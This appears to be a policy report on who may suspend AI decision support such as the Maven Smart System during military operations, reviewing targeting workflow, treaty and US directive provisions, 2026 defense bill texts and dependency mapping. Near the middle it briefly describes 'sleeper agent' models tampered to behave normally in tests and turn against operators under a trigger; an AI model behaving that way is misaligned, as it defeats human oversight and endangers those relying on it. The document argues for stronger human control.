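# Authority to Suspend AI Decision Support in Military Operations and Return to Manual Procedures

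## What is being suspended, and why it must be settled in advance

AI decision support is software that uses machine learning or language models to give commanders and their staffs analysis, recommendations or drafts that people act on. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, nominate targets, compare plans and manage supplies. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks a target with no human input at that moment, decision support leaves the decision to a person, who works from information that software has partly assembled. Sometimes a unit has to stop relying on that information in the middle of an operation because the software has malfunctioned, someone has tampered with its data, or conditions no longer resemble those in its training data. A suspension is an order to stop using AI output for a stated function temporarily while the operation continues. Suspension authority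 is the right to give that order, and a commander assigns it in writing before the operation starts.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces armies' computerised decision aids to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six things such a system does. It takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its contents with others, and exchanges data directly with existing military systems. Some of these functions do not need AI. A shared map is useful even when nobody trusts the model that draws boxes on it, but a staff that cannot separate the two loses the map when it stops the model.

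### The Maven Smart System

The best publicly documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon founded in 2017. Palantir is the main software developer. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the platform combines drone video, satellite images, other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets. Another algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike them, and language models answer questions typed in plain English and help develop courses of action. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version in 2024.

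Maven has spread quickly. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by that September. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands concerned (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). These figures count people who use the platform, whether or not they rely on its AI. They may include someone who checks fuel stocks on the map as well as an analyst who judges detections all day.

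Maven is best known for the claim that it reduces the staff needed for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The corps did this in exercises, and some of the gain surely comes from digital workflow and better access to data rather than AI. Still, a headquarters that staffs itself on that ratio would not have the other 1,980 people on hand if it had to return to manual procedures.

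Other armed forces have their own systems. Ukraine uses Delta. Israel uses Gospel to find buildings and infrastructure, and Lavender to score people by their inferred likelihood of posing a threat. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

### One target, from the satellite to the commander

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the commander's decision fourth, after setting objectives, developing targets and analyzing what could strike them. During target development, a nomination proposes adding something to the list for attack. Suppose the proposed target is a missile launcher at the edge of a wood. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written in 2023, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, describes how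 his headquarters would handle it. Later sources describe what Maven has gained since.

The process begins with a satellite pass. No model has analyzed the new image yet, but AI already has some influence on where the sensors point, because its detections from earlier passes help the staff choose "named areas of interest", the places they will watch.

A vision model then searches the image for the kinds of object it was trained to recognize (launchers, towed guns, radars, ships) and marks the launcher. On a Maven screen, a possible target appears inside a yellow box, and the whole staff sees the detections at the same time. AI probably has more influence at this step than at any other in the sequence, because of what it leaves unmarked. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imagery company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's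 images. Analysts cannot go back over everything the model left unmarked, so if it misses a launcher, the staff will in practice miss it too.

The next step is ranking, which happens again later. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders in the 2026 Iran campaign could have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. A language model may also summarise the reporting. A source familiar with the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model, told CBS News that its main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports. The analyst therefore sees the launcher with a label, a rank and perhaps a written summary.

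The analyst accepts or rejects the detection, which is a real check, and the rejections help developers improve the model. But the analyst is judging a label that is already on the screen, and Wood and colleagues point out that the way a system presents a recommendation can predispose people to accept it even when the whole decision is formally theirs. A confidence score may not help much because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. The check also depends on how much time the analyst has. Army leaders aim to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, which in a cell of 20 would leave 72 seconds for each decision if all 20 did nothing else.

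The staff then vets the launcher against lists and standards that the commander approved earlier. These cover which targets matter most, how good the evidence must be, and what to attack with. AI supplies many of the facts that the staff checks against these human-written rules.

In legal review, a lawyer assesses whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The staff also checks the no-strike list of protected places. AI affects this stage indirectly, because the lawyer reads a file that others compiled with its help. If a summary omitted a report of a clinic behind the wood, the lawyer would have no particular reason to ask about one. Outdated records can make these checks fail with or without AI, as press accounts of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, suggest. Some sensitive targets go through a further review, which the corps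 completed within two hours in a January 2023 exercise.

The commander, or an officer acting for the commander, decides last. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user sees the available strike assets compared by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the attack in the same interface. AI influences which options appear. The commander can still choose an option that isn't shown, but has to think of it unaided. After approval, the software passes the target data and the fire order to the guns. Once damage reports arrive, it can produce a new target list, which an earlier mistake can also affect.

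Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may well be true, but it settles less than it seems to because software has already handled so much by the time a human makes the final decision.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in that time with Maven's help. Over 38 days, Kane and Chaudhry count 13,000 strikes, while Pentagon officials count 13,000 targets. One target can take several strikes, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

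Spread evenly, 1,000 in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is one about every four minutes. No single officer worked at that rate, because many staffs worked in parallel, and planners had presumably prepared some of the targets long before the war. The totals also don't show how many targets started as an AI detection. It seems clear that use of the system climbed with the fighting, so staffs relied on it most in the weeks when losing it would have done the most harm. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports a month-on-month rise of 89 per cent in classified use, and at one point language models were processing about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text they read and write) in a day.

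### Rejecting, cancelling, suspending, withdrawing

Staffs already have several ways of saying no, which are easy to confuse. In the launcher example, an analyst who sees a timber lorry in the yellow box rejects one recommendation. The model keeps running unchanged and will probably box the next timber lorry too.

Now suppose the launcher is real, but the commander learns that refugees have camped beside the wood and calls off the strike. This cancels one attack and leaves the rest of the target list unchanged. The reason may have nothing to do with software.

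Suppose instead that snow has fallen overnight and the analysts are rejecting half of what the model marks. The sensible order may be to stop using the model's vehicle detections in that sector until someone has tested it on snow, and to search the most important areas by eye in the meantime. This order is a suspension because it stops a named function for a limited time while the operation continues.

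Withdrawing a product from service happens at a much higher level, where a government or service headquarters removes the software from every unit, often for contractual, security or legal reasons. This can take months, as with the 2026 order to remove Claude from US government systems.

Something close to the snow case has happened. Soldiers of XVIII Airborne Corps told Probasco's team they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted. It still worked, and they improved it with the developers, who were within reach. In combat the developers may be a continent away, and somebody has to decide what the staff does with the algorithm's output until the fix arrives. Rejecting bad detections one at a time is a poor solution because it requires the same tired people to catch the same fault hundreds of times.

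The order also has to name the function being suspended. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, and they want the debate to avoid the bare word "AI" as far as possible. Their advice is even more useful in an operations room, where the order "Stop using the AI" leaves people guessing whether it covers the detector, the ranking, the report summaries or the whole of Maven.

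### Why the arrangement has to exist before the operation

An order to suspend AI decision support has to fit into existing command arrangements. Delegation means that a commander gives a subordinate the right to decide certain matters but remains answerable for the result. A standing operating procedure is a unit's written routine for recurring tasks. Rules of engagement direct when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. Higher headquarters is any command above the unit. None of these leads to a suspension by itself. A unit can fully obey its rules of engagement while working from a detector that failed yesterday, because those rules govern the use of force and not the software behind the target list.

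The plainest reason to write the arrangement down early is time. An hour's argument over who may stop a detector would last through another 14 targets across the theatre at the Iran campaign's average rate, or about 42 at its first-day rate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools to detect AI failures automatically, or to warn operators when an output is likely to be wrong, generally do not exist yet. The first sign of a failure may therefore be just an analyst's unease, and that analyst needs to know whom to tell.

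Several parties also own, operate or use Maven, and any of them could plausibly believe that suspending its use is somebody else's job. The Marine Corps describes the system as government-owned and contractor-operated. Some Marine headquarters get their accounts through a combatant command above them, and intelligence and artillery officers watch the same detections. Vincent reports that Marine commands must each name an implementation lead for Maven, but the job as described is to coordinate the rollout, and an officer responsible for getting a system into use is an odd choice to decide when to stop using it.

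Authority to suspend AI decision support has to be delegated to units in advance. A unit can ask higher headquarters for permission while its communications work, but an enemy who can corrupt its data may well be jamming its communications too, so the request is most likely to go unanswered when it matters.

The person who stops the system also takes a personal risk. Pentagon leaders want AI in use fast. Their January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and Mazol says of Maven that "everybody wants this". An officer who halts part of Maven mid-campaign goes against that pressure. The officer can be blamed for the delay if the alarm proves false, and will have little evidence of the disaster averted if it was right. This is reasoning from incentives, not a measured effect, but it suggests that a written procedure matters because it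 turns a personal act of defiance into a duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use AI decision support. Stating in the same document who may stop it would be a small addition.

The main worry about suspending too readily is that a needless suspension can also lead to deaths and failed missions. While the staff searches by eye, the launcher at the edge of the wood may fire. Manual work is not a safe baseline either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe recent air campaign planning that ran on spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different commands. If a target moves to the no-strike list but remains a target in somebody's old copy, the result can be dead civilians or an attack on one's own side. Their account shows that switching to manual work brings back some old mistakes,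 but not that the AI-assisted workflow makes fewer overall, because they write partly from experience and do not compare error rates. A cell of 20 also cannot do by hand the work that once took 2,000 people, whatever procedures it follows.

That worry is a good reason to keep suspensions narrow and short, and to give someone restart authority, the right to end a suspension and allow AI output back into use. But the matter still needs to be settled in advance. Kane and Chaudhry observe that operators bypass systems they do not trust. Without an official way to stop one function, some officers will probably stop using it quietly while others carry on, and the commander will no longer know where each part of the picture came from.

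## What law and policy already require

A suspension procedure could draw on a treaty, a US directive, several sets of principles and, in 2026, provisions in both chambers' versions of the US defense bill. Nearly all of these require some means for people to stop the system, but they are much vaguer about who may use it. None of the AI rules now in force clearly requires a fallback, meaning a staffed and practised way of doing the task without the AI. The most detailed, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, leaves out nearly all decision support.

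### The duty to call off an attack

The oldest rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Paragraph 2(b) requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States has not. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

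The commander who calls off the strike on the launcher because refugees have camped beside the wood is doing what paragraph 2(b) requires. That paragraph fits the snow case less well. Suppose the commander learns that the vehicle detector has been wrong half the time since the snow fell, and that it found 40 of the targets on tonight's list. The evidence for all 40 is now weaker, but nothing has become apparent about any one of them, and each may still be a launcher. Paragraph 2(a) is more relevant here, because it requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The law may therefore require the staff to check all 40 again by eye and drop any they cannot confirm. It does not require anyone to switch off the detector, which can keep adding targets to tomorrow's list.

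Paragraph 2(b) also leaves open who must act. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. This is a reasonable reading, since a soldier can hardly have a duty to do something that only the commander may do. But if the commander has not delegated that authority, the analyst who first notices a fault has no duty under this paragraph on the British reading, and the commander may not know about the fault.

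The treaty does not require a fallback, and Article 57 does not oblige a force to keep staff who can verify targets by hand. A force that cannot verify a target should generally hold its fire. That is tolerable for a planned strike on a warehouse, but much less so for a launcher that may be about to fire. Keeping such staff would give the force a better option.

### The "governable" principle and its copies

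In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last principle commits the department to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It applies to AI capabilities in general, so as written it covers a target detector or a report summariser as well as a drone.

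The principle is a design requirement, so a system with an off switch satisfies it even if nobody in the headquarters knows who may use the switch or what the staff would do afterwards. The phrase "unintended behavior" also fits poorly with some of the cases that matter most. A detector that was not trained on snow may be behaving exactly as designed when it fails in snow, and a language model that accurately summarises forged reports is working properly. A sensible officer would stop using either one, but a procedure that copied the principle's wording would invite an argument about whether the behaviour was really unintended.

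The principle very probably still applies to weapons, but its status for decision support is doubtful. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) reprints all five principles and makes them binding on AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Congressional committees were still treating that directive as current policy in mid-2026. For decision support, the principle rests on the 2020 memorandum. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy recast "responsible AI" largely as a matter of keeping ideology out of models. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which include the 2020 principles. A commander could still cite those principles, but it would be unwise to base a suspension procedure on them alone.

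Two international texts contain the same idea in nearly the same words. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, include "governability", which again means the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, gives disengaging or deactivating a system as an example of a suitable safeguard. The State Department explained at the time that the declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. States widely agree on paper that people should be able to turn military AI off, but the number of documents overstates that agreement because they largely repeat one American sentence. Neither international text is legally binding, names who may stop a system, or requires a fallback.

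The United Kingdom's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on "dependable" AI published in November 2024, takes a more administrative approach. It covers AI across defence, including software unrelated to weapons, and requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This gives staff a named person to ask, which the American principles do not. But these officers answer for how their organisations develop and govern AI. They are not duty officers in a headquarters, so a brigade could have a good one in its chain and still not know who may stop a detector. The directive leaves a good deal to the teams that build or buy each system. They must assess its risks, and a fallback to manual procedures seems more likely to come from that work than from any general rule.

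### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

The Department of Defense directive requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to give trained operators clear feedback on the system's status and "clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate system functions". Because the directive refers to "functions", an operator should be able to turn off one thing the weapon does without losing the rest. A headquarters needs the same ability if it wants to stop a decision support system's detector but keep its map. Senior officials must verify that these procedures exist before the department fields a weapon that needs their approval.

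Other clauses would carry over well to a headquarters. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must end it or go back to the operator for more input. Before fielding, a monitoring regime must be in place that can detect changes in the operational environment (such as snow), the data inputs (such as a tampered feed) and the way people use the system. Officials must also have seen a demonstration that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

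The definition of failure is unusually broad, covering any "actual or perceived" loss of function. The listed causes include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, infiltration of the supply chain and unanticipated battlefield situations. Because perceived failures count, an operator would not have to prove that a system had failed before treating it as failed. Under the same definition, minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. A suspension procedure could use both parts of this definition almost unchanged.

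Yet even for weapons, the directive does little to assign authority. It requires that trained operators have procedures for deactivating functions, but it does not specify whether an operator may do so against a superior's wishes or who may turn the function back on. The directive gives combatant commanders five tasks, but assigning that authority is not among them. Nor does it require a fallback. It treats a weapon that stops as having failed safely and leaves the unit's defense after that to tactics and training.

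### Whether the directive reaches decision support

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers weapons but not the systems that now matter most, namely software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think this software has escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly assume that it preserves human judgment, and they want the Pentagon to amend the directive to cover it.

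The directive's text supports them on the main point. It applies to the design, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and its list of exclusions ends with "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Maven does not fire anything, so on an ordinary reading it falls under that exclusion, as does a language model that summarises reports.

The directive's glossary offers a counterargument. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system to include weapons that use autonomy for "engagement-related functions", such as acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, and prioritising the targets that operators have selected. These functions are close to what Maven does. The Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system also includes related equipment that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. Since Maven can pass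 an approved target and a fire order to the guns, a lawyer could try to argue that it has become part of the weapon.

I don't think the argument succeeds for most decision support, because the guns can fire without Maven and did so for decades, but it does show that the directive's boundary is odd. The directive applies to a vehicle detector inside a missile's fire-control computer, so operators must have a procedure for turning it off. It requires nothing for the same detector on a headquarters map, although there the detector feeds every gun and aircraft in the theatre and can do harm on a much larger scale. A person decides whether to fire in both cases, so the human decision alone cannot explain the difference in treatment.

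Reclassifying Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon would bring it under the directive's clause on activating and deactivating functions and its general duties on testing and training, but would not settle who may order a suspension. Nor would it trigger the senior review that the directive requires for most autonomous weapons, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Even when that review is required, a deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

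The amendment that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose also gives no one the power to suspend an AI function, which is more surprising. It would have the Pentagon name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, require operators to review every such target carefully at each stage, keep logs that people can read, and put decision support through the legal review that new weapons receive. These are sensible measures against bad recommendations, and the logs would help a staff work out which targets a faulty model had affected. But an officer accountable for 50 strikes might still lack the right to suspend the detector behind them. The review rule would also struggle at the Iran campaign's pace. If most of the first day's 1,000 or so targets had come from AI, checking each one at every stage would have meant several thousand reviews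 in 24 hours.

One danger on their list makes the missing authority look more serious. Someone may tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but works against its operators when a particular condition arises in use. Researchers have produced such "sleeper agents" in experiments, but there is no publicly known case in a military system. If the danger is real, testing before fielding cannot remove it, so a unit would have to be able to stop a model that had passed every test.

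### What Congress proposed in 2026

The fiscal year 2027 defense bill gave Congress a chance to close the gap, and the two chambers took different approaches. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into statute and add requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include methods of intervention or termination, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The committee also wanted a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The same text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

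The detailed provisions offer less than this wording, which appears to meet all three of a unit's needs. S. 4682, a similarly worded Senate bill published on govinfo, would require mechanisms that let commanders or operators intervene in or terminate "the use of force by the weapon system", but only to the maximum extent practicable and where it suits the system's design. Its provision for manual control covers situations in which autonomous systems are "degraded, jammed, spoofed" or otherwise impaired. These provisions suit a drone, whose operator can take the controls, but they are hard to apply to a headquarters. A ranked target list uses no force that anyone could terminate, and taking manual control of it means finding people who can build the list themselves. A statute with this wording could require the Pentagon to fit every armed drone with an override while leaving a targeting cell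 with no way to work without its software.

Enforcement is also a problem. The Senate committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The Arms Control Association notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* directly addresses decision support. The part drafted by the committee's cyber and technology subcommittee would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The new rules would have to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" operational decisions about the use of force, including operational planning, target development, the matching of weapons to targets, and engagement recommendations.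 That would cover most of what Maven does to the launcher at the edge of the wood. It would probably leave out AI that manages fuel or spare parts, unless somebody could tie the supplies to a particular use of force.

The bill would require the Pentagon to write "realistic and combat-effective requirements for operator intervention, override mechanisms, and operational resilience" for these systems. This is the most promising phrase in any of the texts because "resilience" could well mean a fallback to manual procedures, though it could also mean a second server. The bill lets the Pentagon decide what the term means and who may intervene. Another clause makes clear that nothing has to stop while the Pentagon writes the new policy.

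The subcommittee also proposes a reporting program for AI incidents, which would collect, track and analyse reports from across the department. It would cover cases where an AI system caused unintended operational harm, operated outside its approved limits, or materially degraded mission performance in real-world conditions, as well as near misses. An official would sort each report by whether it needed a response locally, from the program that runs the system, or across the whole department.

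Much of this would help a unit that suspends a function. A suspension would often produce a report, which could warn other headquarters that use the same detector. The text also protects people from retaliation for good-faith reports, such as an analyst's report to Washington that a detector is failing. This would partly help the officer in the previous section who fears blame for a false alarm. But the protection covers only the report, so an officer who stops the detector, and whose unit then misses a target, would have no such protection for the decision to stop it.

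The program also contains something close to a restart rule. If an incident calls for a department-wide response, the department would have to check that any corrective measures in its plan were in place "before continued operational use". This principle is sound and missing from other texts, but it could conflict with what a commander in the field wants. A headquarters that has fixed its own problem might have to wait for a distant official before using the function again. Commanders who expect that delay may hesitate to report a fault, even under a non-punitive program. A unit's written procedure would therefore need to state when its own restart authority gives way to a higher one.

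| Rule | Covers decision support? | Must people be able to stop it? | Who may stop it? | Fallback required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(b) | Only through the attack it feeds | The attack, yes; the software, no | Not named | No |
| US "governable" principle, 2020 | As written, yes; status now doubtful | Yes | Not named | No |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Not named | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes, as an example of a safeguard | Not named | No |
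| UK JSP 936, 2024 | Yes | Largely left to each project | Named officers oversee governance, not operations | Largely left to each project |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not unless it is part of a weapon system | Yes, function by function | Trained operators work the controls; nobody is named to give the order | No |
| Senate committee bill, 2026 | In part; the wording suits weapons | Yes | Commanders or operators | Manual control of the weapon |
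| House subcommittee text, 2026 | Yes, where it bears on the use of force | Yes, in a policy still to be written | Left to that policy | "Operational resilience", undefined |

The nearest thing to a general fallback duty comes from ordinary computer security. The US government's standard catalogue of security controls, which the Pentagon has long applied to its networks, calls for a contingency plan that keeps essential functions going when a system is disrupted, compromised or fails. A commander can use this requirement, but such plans are usually written for outages, which are easier to notice than a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers. A plan that moves the same model to another data centre will also reproduce its wrong answers there. The WARP Act, a proposal separate from the main defense bill, addresses keeping manual skills in use.

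### The compromise text of December 2026

Neither chamber's proposal became law in the summer. On 14 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up its bill, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee released a final version on 8 December (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

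The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps several of the subcommittee's research proposals, including one on a repository of test facilities. It also has a pilot program on automated data security for AI systems. The subcommittee wanted a senior official to review and certify research budgets, under the heading "Budget review and certification", but the corresponding heading in the December text is "Budget review and guidance". A requirement for override mechanisms could likewise survive in a changed form.

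It is not yet confirmed whether the December text keeps the incident program, the revision of Directive 3000.09 and the Senate's fail-safe requirements, or in what words. A unit should treat each of them as a proposal, and not cite it as authority for a suspension, until someone has found it in the signed act. Congress has legislated in this area before. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable parts of the 2026 act. Both deal with whether the Pentagon should approve a system, not with what a headquarters does once an approved system goes wrong.

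### The 30-day rule and the case for speed

While the congressional committees were working on ways to stop AI, the executive branch was pushing to adopt it faster. The January 2026 strategy sets a 30-day deadline for adopting new models and makes a supplier's ability to meet it a main criterion for buying. Under the strategy, the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfectly aligned AI. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, also calls for new models within 30 days. The House Armed Services Committee text that would extend the rules to decision support also sets 30 days as the objective for putting new models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms.

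There is a serious case for approving new models quickly. Models improve so fast that one approved after a year-long process is already out of date, and an enemy with a shorter process would have better tools. Familiar models can also be unsafe. If a detector fails in snow, next month's version may fix it, and a rule that delays that version keeps the fault in service. Directive 3000.09 reflects this need by requiring that developers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. Slow approval can also lead staff to use unapproved tools, which nobody monitors and no commander can formally suspend.

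The House text keeps existing test requirements in force and calls for adversarial tests and supply chain checks. It would also set up a registry of each model's version history, performance and security status. A good registry would help in a suspension. If an update introduced the fault, a headquarters might go back to the previous version instead of doing the whole task by hand, provided that someone had kept that version available.

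A staff learns a model's weaknesses by using it. After three months, the analysts at XVIII Airborne Corps might know that their detector confuses timber lorries with launchers, and roughly how often they normally reject its detections. A replacement may be better on average but make new kinds of mistakes, and the old rejection rate is then of little use. If they got a new model every month or two, they would have to keep relearning this. That seems to me a stronger objection to the 30-day rule than the common complaint that it leaves too little time for tests, because a longer laboratory test would not give the analysts that experience either.

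A force that can stop one function quickly, and carry on without it, can take the risk of adopting new models sooner, because a bad one will do less damage before someone catches it. The Pentagon could reasonably make a working suspension procedure a condition of fast deployment. The 2026 dispute in which it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk showed that it is willing to order a model out of use. So far, though, the deadlines apply only to bringing models into use. The House text would have the department measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update an AI system, and report to Congress every year on its progress towards 30 days. It does not require anyone to measure how long it takes to stop one.

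## Finding out what depends on the AI

A headquarters has to know what relies on an AI function before anyone can write a sensible order to suspend that function. Most staffs would probably get part of this wrong, because they also use a platform like Maven for a good deal of ordinary work that has no obvious connection to AI.

### What else runs on the platform

Marine Corps situation reports are a good example. In these regular summaries, each unit tells the headquarters above it how many people it has, what equipment works and what supplies it has. Units used to write them as documents, which each headquarters merged and passed upwards. In June 2026 the Marine Corps ordered all units to switch to ODIN, an application inside Maven, on 7 July. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) says that ODIN uses AI to combine the figures automatically, and expects it to become the "single source of truth" for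 operational data and to end manual, document-based reporting.

If a Marine headquarters shuts Maven off after finding that an intruder has tampered with it, the headquarters loses both the vehicle detector and the official way to report a fuel shortage. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) orders commanders to activate their Maven licences and names no other way to send the report. A separate task order was due to give detailed instructions and may name one. Marines who typed these reports in June can presumably still do so for now.

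Maven has absorbed many older tools in this way. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the number of systems it has reportedly replaced as "six, eight, ten". In March 2026, in remarks that CSIS quotes, he had spoken of "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them by hand. The exact number matters less than whether the old systems are still usable, because a replaced system is a fallback only if it still runs and people know how to use it. Stanley did not name the systems, so outsiders cannot tell which of them still work. The list will probably grow, since Croxton reports that the Pentagon is adding force readiness, supply chain and budget data.

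*MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), from the Mission Command Center of Excellence, describes how a support group in Puerto Rico began moving from the Command Post Computing Environment to Maven. The older system runs on stacks of servers and displays friendly and enemy positions. Maven needs only a user licence, which spares the unit a lot of heavy equipment, but it works only with a connection to wherever the software runs. A unit that kept one old stack, and someone who could operate it, might still have a map after losing Maven. People who can operate the older system may become hard to find. Stenson (2026) reports in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* that the Army's staff college plans to put Maven into its core course, so that graduates know the system their units use.

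The instructors in Puerto Rico also taught soldiers to build their own Maven applications, and copied tools from the unit the group was about to replace. Dependencies on tools like these are the easiest to miss, because the tools may not be on any central list and the person who built them may have gone home with the previous unit.

Armed forces have good reason to put everything on one platform. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before the project, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Modern War Institute's *A Solution Desperately Seeking Problems*, however, argues that a decentralised system may be more secure because an enemy who gets into one part does not get into everything. It cites the hack that disrupted the satellite internet company Viasat's network as Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Cukor's figures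 are a recollection rather than a measurement, but the gain is probably large enough that armed forces will keep consolidating. As they do, they will lose more at once whenever a platform goes down.

### Mapping the dependencies

The first step is to list the staff's workflows. The best starting point is what the staff produces in a day, such as the target list, the intelligence summary and the fuel forecast, with each item traced back through the tasks behind it. Starting from a software inventory would miss AI built into other software. Someone should also watch a shift at work, because the written procedure may describe how the staff worked before Maven.

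The next job is to mark every AI step and every data feed. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses a diagram that works well for this. People's tasks go in one lane and the software's in another, and arrows show where information crosses between them. Each arrow into the human lane marks a place where someone could act on bad output. The feeds should include networks, data centres and suppliers as well as sensors. They should also include computing capacity, since a backup model needs something to run on. Harper quotes a senior Pentagon official who called computing capacity "one of our biggest challenges" because classified work needs secure machines.

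The next and slowest task is to follow each output forward and record what later steps do with it. Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary airport where an AI recommends a landing order for aircraft. Controllers who cannot understand a recommendation in time may make opposite mistakes, either learning to ignore the system or accepting its advice without understanding it.

In Maven the chain can be longer. A former technology chief of the program has said that language models can take in thousands of the vision models' detections and look for patterns over time. A timber lorry that the detector labelled as a launcher at noon could appear that evening in a written summary of enemy movements, without the yellow box that would show readers it came from the detector. Suspending the detector at one o'clock would not remove the false label. The record therefore has to show where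 outputs accumulate, including databases, saved target lists and the screens of neighbouring headquarters.

The staff should now rate the harm from each function twice, once for wrong output and once for no output, because a single rating of "critical" hides the difference. If a report summariser leaves out a clinic, people there may die, and nobody will have seen a warning. Without the summariser, analysts read the reports themselves and finish later, so it is a good candidate for early suspension. Losing a model that warns of incoming missiles is worse than getting a false alarm from it, because a false alarm sends people to shelter unnecessarily, while a missing alarm can kill them. The rating for no output should also state how long the function is unavailable. A day without the fuel forecast may do no harm, but a fortnight without it could leave vehicles stranded.

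Larwood and colleagues suggest finding the ways an output can be wrong by asking how often it is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same answer. They also ask whether a small change in the input changes the answer a lot, how the system reports its uncertainty, and how well it performs at the edge of the conditions it was designed for, which is where the snow-covered detector fails.

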